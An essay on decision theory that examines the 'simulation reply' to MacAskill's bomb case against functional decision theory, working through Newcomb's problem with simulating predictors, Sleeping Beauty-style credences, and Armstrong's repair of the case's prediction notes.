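# The simulation reply to the bomb case against functional decision theory

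## The bomb case and the reply that you may be the simulation

The bomb case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. William MacAskill devised it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) as an objection to functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a replacement for the two theories that academic philosophers mostly choose between. In the bomb case, an agent can see a live bomb in a box, and according to FDT she should take that box anyway. MacAskill counts this among the problems he thinks are fatal to the theory. Some of FDT's defenders answer with the simulation reply, which holds that the agent who sees the bomb may be a simulation that a predictor ran to find out what the real person would do, and that for a simulation, taking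 the box is harmless and even useful.

### Newcomb's problem and four theories of choice

The dispute grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time forecast her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. By the time she chooses, the predictor has left and the contents of the boxes are fixed.

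According to causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Her choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. Whatever the chance that it is full, two-boxing brings her $1,000 more, so she two-boxes. A competent predictor usually foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

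Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her taking it. Given that she one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be empty and her expected payoff is $11,000, so she one-boxes.

EDT looks better here, but it looks worse in a long-standing philosophical case. In that case, smoking is harmless, and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. On the standard reading of EDT, the agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining would not protect her. A CDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule under which an agent one-boxes and smokes.

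Their rule starts from the agent's decision function, the mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and gives an act. Under FDT, she should choose as if she were setting the output of that function wherever anything computes it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them, yet both display 7336, and both would display something else if the sum came out differently. They call this subjunctive dependence. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator, because if her function had given "two-box", the forecast would have been "two-box" as well. So the FDT agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and one-boxes. The lesion does not compute her decision function, so she also smokes. They admit that the theory has a central gap. The agent must suppose that a mathematical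 function has an output it does not in fact have, and nobody has a general method for working out what else would then be different.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first proposed, is closely related to FDT. A UDT agent follows a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. She picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities she held before observing anything. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to one-box. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, treats FDT as an umbrella term for theories of this family and UDT as the more concrete example. People who argue about the bomb case tend to use the two names interchangeably.

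EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree when the agent can see inside the boxes. In a variant due to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent, seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose she sees that both are full. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000. She uses the observation to identify which output she is setting, here her function's output for the input "both boxes full", but doesn't rule out the possibilities that the observation excludes. If that output is "take one", she can expect about $990,000; if it is "take both", the predictor will probably have left the box empty, and she can expect about $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she should reason this way even while she is looking at the million.

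### The bomb case and the road to Left

MacAskill's case replaces the visible million with a visible bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor forecast her choice "by running a simulation of you" and watching what it did. If the predictor had forecast Left, that box would be empty. The predictor forecast Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left and wrote a note to tell her so. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life, and she will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice.

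It matters to the argument that the agent is alone. In ordinary life there can be good reasons to accept a loss that looks pointless, such as keeping a reputation for not giving in. This agent has no reputation to keep and no future predictor to impress, so she gains nothing afterwards by burning.

CDT and EDT agree that she should take Right, because she can see the bomb in Left and paying $100 is much better than dying.

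An FDT agent gets to Left as follows. The output she is setting is what her decision function gives for this input, a visible bomb together with the note. Suppose the output is Left. The predictor's simulation computed the same function, so it went Left too (assuming that the simulated agent faced the same scene), and the predictor put no bomb in the box. The exception is the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor slipped, and there she burns. Now suppose that the output is Right. The simulation went Right, the bomb is in Left, and she pays $100, apart from an equally rare slip that would have left her an empty box for free. If B is the loss from burning to death, in dollars, the comparison comes to this:

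- Left: an expected loss of B ÷ 10²⁴
- Right: an expected loss of just under $100

FDT favors Left unless she values her life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars, a hundred trillion trillion. It does take the fire into account, but gives it a tiny weight, even though from her position the fire is certain if she takes Left.

Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted this kind of result before MacAskill posed his case. In one of their examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to expose something that would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends the letter only after predicting that the victim will pay, and makes that prediction wrongly for 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of $900, while a victim who pays is certain to lose $1,000. So the FDT agent refuses, even after she receives the letter and knows that this blackmailer predicted wrongly.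 If the error rate were somewhat above 0.1%, she would pay. The bomb case has the same arithmetic, with a far worse loss and a far smaller chance of it.

One commenter under MacAskill's post objected that the example relies on pairing a horrible death with a minute probability. Most people would refuse to press a button that pays $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, so their horror at Left may show only that people handle minute probabilities badly. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This is a fair point about why the intuition is so strong, but the problem keeps its structure with the fine, because an agent who took Left would still knowingly pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100.

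### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring her should take the act with the best outcome. She doesn't need expected utility, which is a tool for handling uncertainty. In the bomb case, the agent knows that the bomb is in Left, that taking Left means burning and that taking Right means losing $100, yet an FDT agent takes Left.

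He anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that she gives full credence to whatever counts as her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty anyway.

Several commenters objected to the principle itself, using a case from Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take her to town only if she will really pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in town, she knows what each choice leads to, and keeping the money leaves her better off, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep it. But a traveller known to follow that principle never gets the ride. This weakens the principle as an objection to functional decision theory, because nobody who thinks the traveller should pay can accept it as stated. It does not support taking Left, however, and someone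 could reasonably pay the driver and still refuse to take Left and burn to death.

The usual defence of Left judges the choice ex ante, before the agent has seen what is in the boxes. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) argues that an agent disposed to take Left almost never meets a bomb, and keeps both her life and her $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion situations. Demski compares the complaint about the remaining situation to that of a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the underlying consideration as something like "cooperating with your past self". MacAskill rejects this defence because he sees no reason to judge an agent by how she fares in worlds she isn't in.

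### The simulation reply, premise by premise

The ex ante defence grants that the agent in front of the bomb will burn if she takes Left. The simulation reply does not grant even that. It takes up one detail of the story, the predictor's method, and runs like this:

1. To make the forecast, the predictor ran a simulation of the agent, and the simulated agent chose between Left and Right.
2. The simulated agent saw what the real agent sees, a bomb in Left and a note.
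3. An agent who sees the bomb therefore cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one.
4. If she is the simulated agent, her taking Left burns no real person, and it leads the predictor to keep the bomb out of the real agent's box.
5. So it is reasonable for her to take Left.

Philosophers call the doubt in premise 3 self-locating uncertainty. The agent may know everything about what the world is like, including that it contains one simulated chooser and one real one, and still not know which of them she is.

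This gives the reply an advantage over the ex ante defence. Guaranteed Payoffs applies only to an agent who is certain what her acts will bring. If she may be the simulated agent, she isn't certain, because Left might burn her or might save somebody else from the bomb. She can therefore accept MacAskill's principle and still take Left. Premises 1 to 4 do not by themselves settle whether she should. Left still kills her if she is the real agent, so she needs some credence that she is simulated and some concern for the person outside the simulation. Premise 2 also adds to the story, since MacAskill never says what the simulated agent saw.

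### Where the reply comes from

The simulation reply has a forerunner slightly older than the bomb case. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to FDT's advice on blackmail, arguing that if one small payment will save you from ruin, it is irrelevant that people who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed, because you are being blackmailed now. In January 2019 a user called dxu replied on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this theory was developed, that the person being blackmailed "could be either the real you or a hypothetical", and that the decision whether to pay determines which. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real one, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

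MacAskill's post gave the idea a case that involves an actual simulation. One commenter called the bomb example underdefined and split it into two cases. If the predictor simulated you reading a forecast that you would go Right, the commenter said, you should go Left, because you are "almost certainly a simulation". The reasoning seems to be that an agent disposed to take Left faces a physical bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases, whereas her simulated counterpart faces a bomb every time. If the predictor used some other method and you know that the forecast was Right, the same commenter said you should take Right. This early version of the reply therefore already makes the case for Left depend on the predictor's method. Another commenter argued that since "there is both a simulated you and a real you", Right no longer has a guaranteed payoff. That commenter also stated an assumption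 that others leave implicit, that identical copies care at least a little about each other's welfare. A third accepted that an agent who sees the bomb might be the simulation, but concluded that a purely selfish agent should still take Right.

The reply was still in circulation seven years later. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, quotes the bomb case in full and reports hearing from "a lot of functional decision theorists" that, for all you know, you are the algorithm the predictor is running. He words the reply for Newcomb's problem, where the useful output is "one-box", but presents it as a defence of FDT's verdict on the bomb. He finds it bizarre for two reasons. First, he knows that he is not a simulated algorithm, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the algorithm is not. Second, if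 he were the algorithm, he would care about himself and not about his counterpart in the real world, so he would have no reason to output anything in particular.

Defenders answered both points in comments on the LessWrong copy of the post. One wrote that if he were in a simulation, he would want the version of himself outside it "to be happy too". He added that if the agent can tell that she is conscious and the simulation is not, the two differ in a way that could affect their choices, and the simulation is a poor predictor.

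The evidence that defenders of FDT rely on the reply is thin. It consists of comment threads and one critic's account of his conversations. None of the derivations in Yudkowsky and Soares depends on the reply.

### How the reply differs from FDT's own argument

A footnote in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes the two arguments, which are easy to confuse because both favour Left and both appeal to the predictor's simulation. An agent who thinks she may be a simulation believes she can influence either her physical act or the prediction, "but not both". On FDT and similar views, her decision influences both.

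In the bomb case, the FDT agent considers a single output, which determines both what the simulated agent did and what the real agent will do. She calculates that Left is better without using any probability that she is one or the other. In the simulation reply, there are two individuals with one act each, and the agent does not know which act is hers. If she is the real agent, her taking Left only sets off the bomb. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), describes the outlook behind FDT when he suggests thinking of the agent as the algorithm that its instances carry out, rather than as any one instance. An agent who thinks of herself this way does not need to ask which instance she is.

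In Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent looking at two full boxes remarks that her present line of thought is "(maybe) implemented by my body". She doubts whether her procedure for full boxes will ever move her body, not whether she is a simulation. If that procedure outputs "take both", the predictor will probably show her an empty box, and the procedure will never move her body. Her doubt therefore concerns something that depends on the procedure's output. In the simulation reply, by contrast, the agent is already either the real person or the simulation, and no choice of hers can change which. dxu's remark about blackmail, where paying or refusing decides whether you are real, is thus closer to FDT's own reasoning than to the simulation reply it anticipates.

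The two arguments also rest on different assumptions. FDT's argument requires the agent to make sense of her decision function giving an output that it does not give. The simulation reply does not require this, because the simulated agent's choice causes the forecast in the ordinary way. It requires instead that the chooser could be the simulated agent and that she care what happens to the real one. A causal decision theorist who grants those two things can use the reply without accepting FDT, and that was its original purpose. Cooper and colleagues trace the idea to writers such as Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, who argued that a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem should be unsure whether she is the real chooser or the predictor's simulation of her.

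## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the chooser

The simulation reply is easier to assess in Newcomb's problem, where people first proposed it and where neither choice kills the agent. If the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by simulating her, and she is the simulation, then the predictor has not filled the opaque box yet, and her choice causes it to be full or empty.

### Where the idea came from

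At least three people seem to have independently had the idea that the chooser in Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's simulation. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reports that he wrote a paper about it twenty years earlier and that the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected it. He also credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who blogged the idea in November 2005, and a blogger called "Count Iblis", who did so a month later. Philosophers had come close earlier. David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict whether he would take the thousand dollars was to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds it strange that such passages show no awareness that the reader might be the replica.

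In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagines a chooser whose mind wanders to a counsellor at summer camp and some hidden candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. The predictor would have to forecast the memory to forecast that choice. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", by analogy with the hardest problems in a complexity class, because anyone who can do it can predict everything else about you. He concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of you, and that you cannot tell whether you are the copy, even by pinching yourself, because the copy does the same.

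One reader objected that the predictor only has to forecast a choice of boxes, which might involve just a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on any feeling or memory. That answer works for someone who decides by counting letters, but many people decide by an argument they have already read. The same reader pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check who knew and accepted it, and then taking both boxes would be best again.

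When another reader suggested that a simulator could change the boxes afterwards, Aaronson replied that even a simulated chooser aims, "by assumption", to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. The simulation reply to the bomb case depends on the same assumption.

Neal's 2006 version appears in a warning about fantastic thought experiments. He argues that people accept an assumption that is false of our world, then keep reasoning from premises that conflict with that assumption. He thinks an almost infallible predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain and simulate her thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, then "you have no way of knowing that you are not this being". He recommends taking one box, assuming that the simulated "you" has sympathy for the real one, or perhaps that you already meant to give the money to charity. The charity version is neater because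 both choosers want the same thing without having to care about each other.

Neal uses the idea to answer one of Nozick's arguments for taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise you to take both. Neal replies that the friend may not exist, if the predictor simulated you but not him. If the friend does exist and understands the situation, Neal says, he will tell you to take only the opaque box.

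Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) takes a different approach. Cooper and colleagues list two of its chapters among the arguments that a choice influences both the act and the prediction. In Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the surroundings and runs a faster-than-real-time simulation from it, but his argument for one-boxing does not rely on the possibility that the chooser is inside the simulation.

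Drescher argues instead from an example about raising his hand. In a deterministic universe, only some states of the world a billion years ago lead by physical law to his hand being up now. He can neither change nor cause the past state, but if he raised his hand, the past state would be one of those, and he says he has as much choice about that as about raising his hand. In the same way, if he took one box, the predictor's snapshot would have been one that leads to one-boxing, and that box would be full. Drescher calls this a "would be-if" relation and admits he has no full theory of it. His reasoning is much closer to FDT than to Aaronson's.

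### The calculation with one simulation

Cooper and colleagues give the simulation argument in its simplest form. The agent has credence one half that she is the real agent and one half that she is the simulated one, and she wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. If she is the simulated agent, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

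0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A CDT agent who accepts these credences takes one box. Her choice is consistent with CDT, since she still considers only what her act causes. The usual causal argument for two-boxing works only for someone who chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff even if her credence in being simulated is well below one half. The possible gain is a thousand times the possible loss, so any credence above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, is enough. In the bomb case, the possible gain if the agent is simulated is far smaller relative to the possible loss if she is real.

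### A predictor that simulates only some of the time

The credence becomes harder to settle when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. An agent who plans to one-box can expect $750,000, and one who plans to two-box can expect $251,000, so one-boxing is the better policy ex ante.

They model this predictor as one that first flips a coin:

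- On heads, it runs no simulation and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, with equal chances.
- On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes.

On heads, the box is full half the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. On tails, it is always full for a one-boxer and always empty for a two-boxer. Overall, a one-boxer finds it full 75% of the time and a two-boxer 25%.

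An agent who faces the boxes and knows all this is in the same position as the subject of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about belief. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flip a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The question is how likely she should think it is, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. In the Newcomb case, the choice is made once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the agent cannot tell these occasions apart.

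A halfer says the probability of heads is still one half when Beauty wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once and so learns nothing new by waking. The Newcomb agent likewise knew that she would face the boxes at least once. On the halfer's view, she keeps credence 1/2 in tails and divides it equally between the two choosers in the tails world, so her credence that she is the simulated one is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

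A thirder says the probability of heads is 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. In the predictor case, a thirder likewise weights each world by its number of choosers. The tails world has twice as many choosers as the heads world, so it gets a probability of 2/3. Half of the choosers in the tails world are simulated, so the thirder's credence in being simulated is 1/3.

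| Who the agent might be | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| The real agent, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The real agent, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The simulated agent, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Neal's 2006 paper reinforces the case for thirding with a bet that Beauty is offered at every awakening, which wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If her credence in tails is one half, she turns it down. But a Beauty who always accepts wins $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, so she profits on average. A halfer can answer that the bet pays twice after tails, so its profitability doesn't show what she should believe.

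In the Newcomb case, a CDT agent one-boxes on either rule. The expected advantage of one-boxing is $250,000 − $750 = $249,250 for a halfer, whose credence in being simulated is 1/4, and about $332,667 for a thirder, whose credence is 1/3. The two rules can disagree if the transparent box holds more. If it holds $400,000, one-boxing is still the better policy ex ante, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. A thirder who follows CDT one-boxes, because the expected advantage is about $66,667. A halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, because one-boxing has an expected gain of $250,000 and an expected loss of $300,000.

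This holds for other numbers too. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that when a problem depends on the agent only through exact copies of her, the best policy ex ante is always compatible with CDT plus a general form of thirding. Cooper and colleagues build on that result. So if a CDT agent wants to reach the ex ante verdict through doubts about who she is, she has to take a side in the unresolved Sleeping Beauty dispute.

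### Neal's account of thought simulation

Neal's 2026 paper has the most detailed treatment of a predictor that simulates the chooser. Neal defends CDT and recommends taking both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on a person's group. He makes an exception for a predictor that measures the agent's brain and body in an examination room, simulates her future deliberation on a fast computer, and fills the boxes before she enters the room where she will choose. The computer must also simulate that room, down to the moment when her pencil breaks.

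Neal assumes a physicalist and functionalist view of consciousness, on which having a mind depends on what a physical system does, not on what it is made of. On that view, a detailed enough simulation of the agent is itself conscious. Its thoughts feel the same from the inside as the real agent's, so someone having those thoughts cannot use them to tell which of the two she is. A reader who rejects functionalism need not accept the rest of the argument. If the simulation has no inner life, anyone who is conscious knows that she is real, and Neal thinks she should treat this predictor like the ones that use categories.

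Neal acknowledges that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state without disturbing it. He thinks a predictor could probably, in principle, make a conscious being quite similar to the chooser, but for some people that being might still choose differently. An artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal treats that case as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program make two conscious beings or one. The answer matters to anyone who bases her credence on the number of choosers.

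Neal also concedes that this may no longer be Newcomb's problem. In the original story, the agent is certain that the predictor filled the boxes before she chose, but here she isn't. He says that if this certainty is required, a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

With these points granted, he sets out what the real agent receives in each of four situations:

| | You are real; the simulated agent took one box | You are real; the simulated agent took both | You are simulated; the real agent takes one box | You are simulated; the real agent takes both |
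|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better if you are real, and one-boxing is better if you are simulated. If you think the two are equally likely, CDT favors one-boxing by an expected $499,500, as before. This advantage does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, because in each case the difference in payoff between one-boxing and two-boxing is the same whatever the other chooser does.

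An EDT agent also takes one box, but she calculates her expected advantage as $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. She treats her own choice as evidence about the other chooser's, and that evidence is weaker when the predictor is less accurate. When R is close to one, her figure is about twice the CDT figure. Neal explains that each of the two choosers contributes $499,500 by one-boxing, and that an EDT agent counts both contributions while a CDT agent counts only her own.

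All of this assumes that a simulated agent wants the real agent to get the money. If she doesn't, Neal says, she should decide as if she were real, and a CDT agent would then take both boxes again. He finds such indifference bizarre, because her thoughts are nearly identical to the real agent's and she is never sure that she isn't the real agent.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run more than one and predict the majority choice. Neal works out the case of three simulations. He assumes that the three simulated choosers and the real one may randomise, each taking one box with the same probability p.

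The predictor fills the box if at least two of the three simulated agents take one box, which happens with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The real agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). It is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it exceeds the payoff from always one-boxing by eight cents.

An agent gains only eight cents by occasionally taking both boxes. The gain exists because a single simulated agent who takes both boxes does no harm as long as the other two take only one, and the occasional two-box choice may turn out to be the real agent's.

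The agent reaches the same figure from the inside. There are three simulated choosers and one real one, so she has credence 3/4 that she is simulated. In that case her choice matters only if the other two simulated agents split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected advantage of one-boxing is then

−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

This is zero at p ≈ 0.99983. At that value she is indifferent between the two acts and has no reason to regret whichever one her randomising selects. Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always choose alike. That seems right for simulations that randomise separately. But the result doesn't count against the view that the choosers share a policy, because they all use the same p in Neal's calculation.

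### A causal decision theorist can say the same

If a chooser's doubt about whether she is the simulation can justify one-boxing, it can do so for a CDT agent too. A defender of FDT who relies on that doubt has therefore given no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. Neal similarly concludes that because EDT and CDT agree when the predictor simulates the chooser, the case does not help to decide between them. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses this doubt to argue explicitly for one-boxing within CDT. Its author assumes that a simulated agent would work for her real counterpart's benefit, and admits that this "may be a failure point of the theory".

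In the 2026 exchange over Bentham's Bulldog's essay, one reader called the simulation argument an argument against FDT, on the grounds that it shows how plain CDT can justify one-boxing. Newcomb's problem is one of the main reasons people give for abandoning CDT, and that reason is weaker if CDT agents can collect the million too. But the argument does not contradict any of FDT's premises, so at most it removes some of the motivation for the theory.

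Defenders of FDT can accept all of this, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument never relied on the chooser's doubt about who she is. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue for FDT from a wider set of problems, including a new one in which the best act is one that CDT rules out as causally dominated. If FDT is right about those problems, it does not need to be the only theory that gets Newcomb's problem right.

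This reasoning may only help a CDT agent so far, because she has to decide which things in the world count as copies of her, and CDT does not tell her how. An FDT agent has a similar difficulty, since she has to know what else computes her decision function, so the problem gives neither theory much of an advantage.

Cooper and colleagues show that the simulation approach applies more widely than one might expect. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice with no memory in between. Theodora's probability of cooperating rises nonlinearly with Dorothea's. For one such curve, Dorothea can model each of Theodora's decisions as following the majority of three simulations of Dorothea with probability 5/6. Since there are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, she has credence 1/7 that she is real, and with that credence CDT allows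 the policy that is best ex ante. The method fails when the dependence between the two choosers is discontinuous. For some problems of that kind, no reasonable rule for assigning such credences makes CDT always compatible with the best policy.

Even where the method works, CDT may allow other policies besides the best one, as Neal's three simulations show. Suppose the agent expects every other chooser to take both boxes. Then p is zero, the simulated agents never split, and her own choice cannot change the majority. By Neal's formula, one-boxing has an expected advantage of −$250, so she takes both boxes. The others reason in the same way, and the real agent leaves with $1,000. A CDT agent who expects this outcome has no reason to choose differently, however sure she is that she may be a simulation. An FDT agent avoids this outcome because she compares what happens when all the choosers take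 both boxes with what happens when they all take one.

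## What the simulated agent is shown

In the original Newcomb's problem, the opaque box looks the same whether it is full or empty, so the real agent and the simulated one automatically see the same scene. In the bomb case the boxes are open, so a predictor that simulates the agent has to choose what to show in the simulated Left box before it knows what will be in the real one. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* leaves that choice unspecified, since MacAskill's predictor forecasts only "whether you would choose Left or Right". Yudkowsky and Soares specified what the agent sees in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

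### If the simulated box is empty

Wei Dai pointed out the gap in a 2019 comment under MacAskill's post. Suppose the simulated agent sees an empty Left box. She takes Left, because it is free and Right costs $100, so the predictor forecasts Left and leaves the real box empty. If a real agent finds a bomb there anyway, she can infer that the predictor has made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and Dai says she should take Right. Another commenter thought it more likely that she had false information about the predictor, but agreed that she should take Right.

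UDT gives the same advice. Compare the policy "always take Left" with "take Left unless there is a bomb in it". The predictor shows the simulated agent an empty box, so it forecasts Left under either policy, and the real agent almost always leaves without paying. The policies lead to different results only when the predictor errs. If B is again the loss from burning to death, in dollars, the expected losses are:

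- Always Left: B ÷ 10²⁴
- Left unless there is a bomb: $100 ÷ 10²⁴

The cautious policy is better for anyone who would rather lose $100 than burn. The tiny probability that made Left look attractive in the original calculation now appears on both sides of the comparison, so it makes no difference. The same reasoning applies if the simulated agent chooses between closed boxes with no note. What the agent would do on seeing a bomb doesn't affect the forecast, so she loses nothing by planning to avoid it.

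If the simulated agent sees an empty box, MacAskill's bomb case is not a counterexample to functional decision theory, so the simulation reply is not needed. The reply would also fail, because an agent who sees a bomb knows that she is not the simulated agent.

One reader of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asked why an FDT agent wouldn't simply adopt the rule "Take left, unless you see evidence that Omega put the bomb there". (Omega is a common name for the predictor.) Whether this rule is best depends on what the simulated agent sees. It is the best rule if the simulated box is empty. But if that box has a bomb in it, the agent takes Right in the simulation, and her real counterpart then finds a bomb and pays $100 to take Right.

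In Dai's other possibility, the simulated agent sees a bomb. The real agent then cannot rule out that she is the simulated one, so the simulation reply can apply. Dai considered this version a real difficulty for UDT as a theory for human beings, because people may care only about themselves.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defense of FDT, argues that the simulated agent has to observe the same relevant things as the real one, because otherwise the difference would influence the decision and break the subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor. The post concludes that MacAskill is wrong to describe the agent as taking Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. But a predictor can run an agent's decision function with an empty box as input and learn what she does there, even if she would do something else on seeing a bomb. The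 post identifies what the predictor must do for FDT to recommend Left, but does not establish that MacAskill's predictor does it.

### Why the note may be uninformative

In 2026 Stuart Armstrong, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, argued in comments on Bentham's Bulldog's essay that the predictor's note gives the agent no information about the bomb. The predictor bases its forecast on a simulation of the agent, and for the simulation to be faithful, the simulated agent must read the same note as the real one. The predictor therefore has to write the note before it has a forecast and leave that note in the real room whatever the simulated agent did, so the wording would be the same with or without a bomb.

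If the boxes were closed and the agent had only such a note as evidence, she could ignore it. An agent who takes Left would almost certainly find the box empty, so she would not be knowingly choosing to burn to death.

Armstrong wanted an example in which the note is accurate, the predictor errs as rarely as MacAskill stipulates, and the FDT agent still has to take Left. The first two conditions are easy to satisfy. Suppose everyone knows that the predictor ignores the simulation and always places the bomb and leaves the note. Every agent then takes Right, so a forecast of Right is almost never wrong. But the bomb no longer depends on anyone's choice, so the FDT agent also takes Right and pays the $100.

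The same difficulty arises even if the agent does not need the note because the boxes are open and she can see the bomb. If the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left and takes Left, the predictor leaves the real Left box empty, so the real agent sees something different. No predictor can follow MacAskill's rule for placing the bomb and also guarantee that every agent's real scene matches the simulated one.

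A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* reached a similar conclusion by counting decision functions. Without notes, there are two to compare, one that gives Left and one that gives Right. If the agent may find no note, a note forecasting Left or one forecasting Right, there are three inputs and 2³ = 8 possible functions. One of these functions makes the agent do the opposite of whatever the note forecasts. Every honest note she reads is then a wrong prediction, so a predictor that errs at most once in 10²⁴ cases can almost never leave her one. The commenter concluded that MacAskill had taken FDT's verdict from a problem without notes and applied it to a problem with them.

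MacAskill never says that the predictor would be equally reliable with an agent determined to defy it, so criticizing his case on that assumption is too harsh. But if the agent can read a forecast before she chooses, the predictor needs a procedure for agents who would make the forecast false.

### Armstrong's repair

Armstrong then supplied such a procedure. Call a note announcing a bomb in Left the "bomb note", and a note announcing that Left is empty the "all-clear note". The predictor works as follows:

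1. It runs the agent with the bomb note. If she takes Right, it places the bomb and leaves that note.
2. If she takes Left, it runs her again with the all-clear note. If she takes Left again, it leaves the box empty and leaves that note.
3. If she takes Right in the second run, it runs her with no note, forecasts whatever she does, and leaves no note.

The procedure always produces a forecast, and any note in the real room matches the contents of the box. Three kinds of agent fare differently under it:

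| Agent | Simulated with the bomb note | Simulated with the all-clear note | What the real agent finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes Left | Takes Left | Takes Left | An empty box and the all-clear note; she pays nothing |
| Takes Left unless there is a bomb | Takes Right | No second run | A bomb and the bomb note; she pays $100 |
| Defies every note | Takes Left | Takes Right | No note; the third run decides about the bomb |

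An agent who always takes Left finds the bomb note in the real room only if the predictor has made a mistake. Because she would take Left even after finding the note, she normally gets an empty box, so FDT favours Left. The repaired case therefore meets all of Armstrong's conditions, and he accepted that it was coherent.
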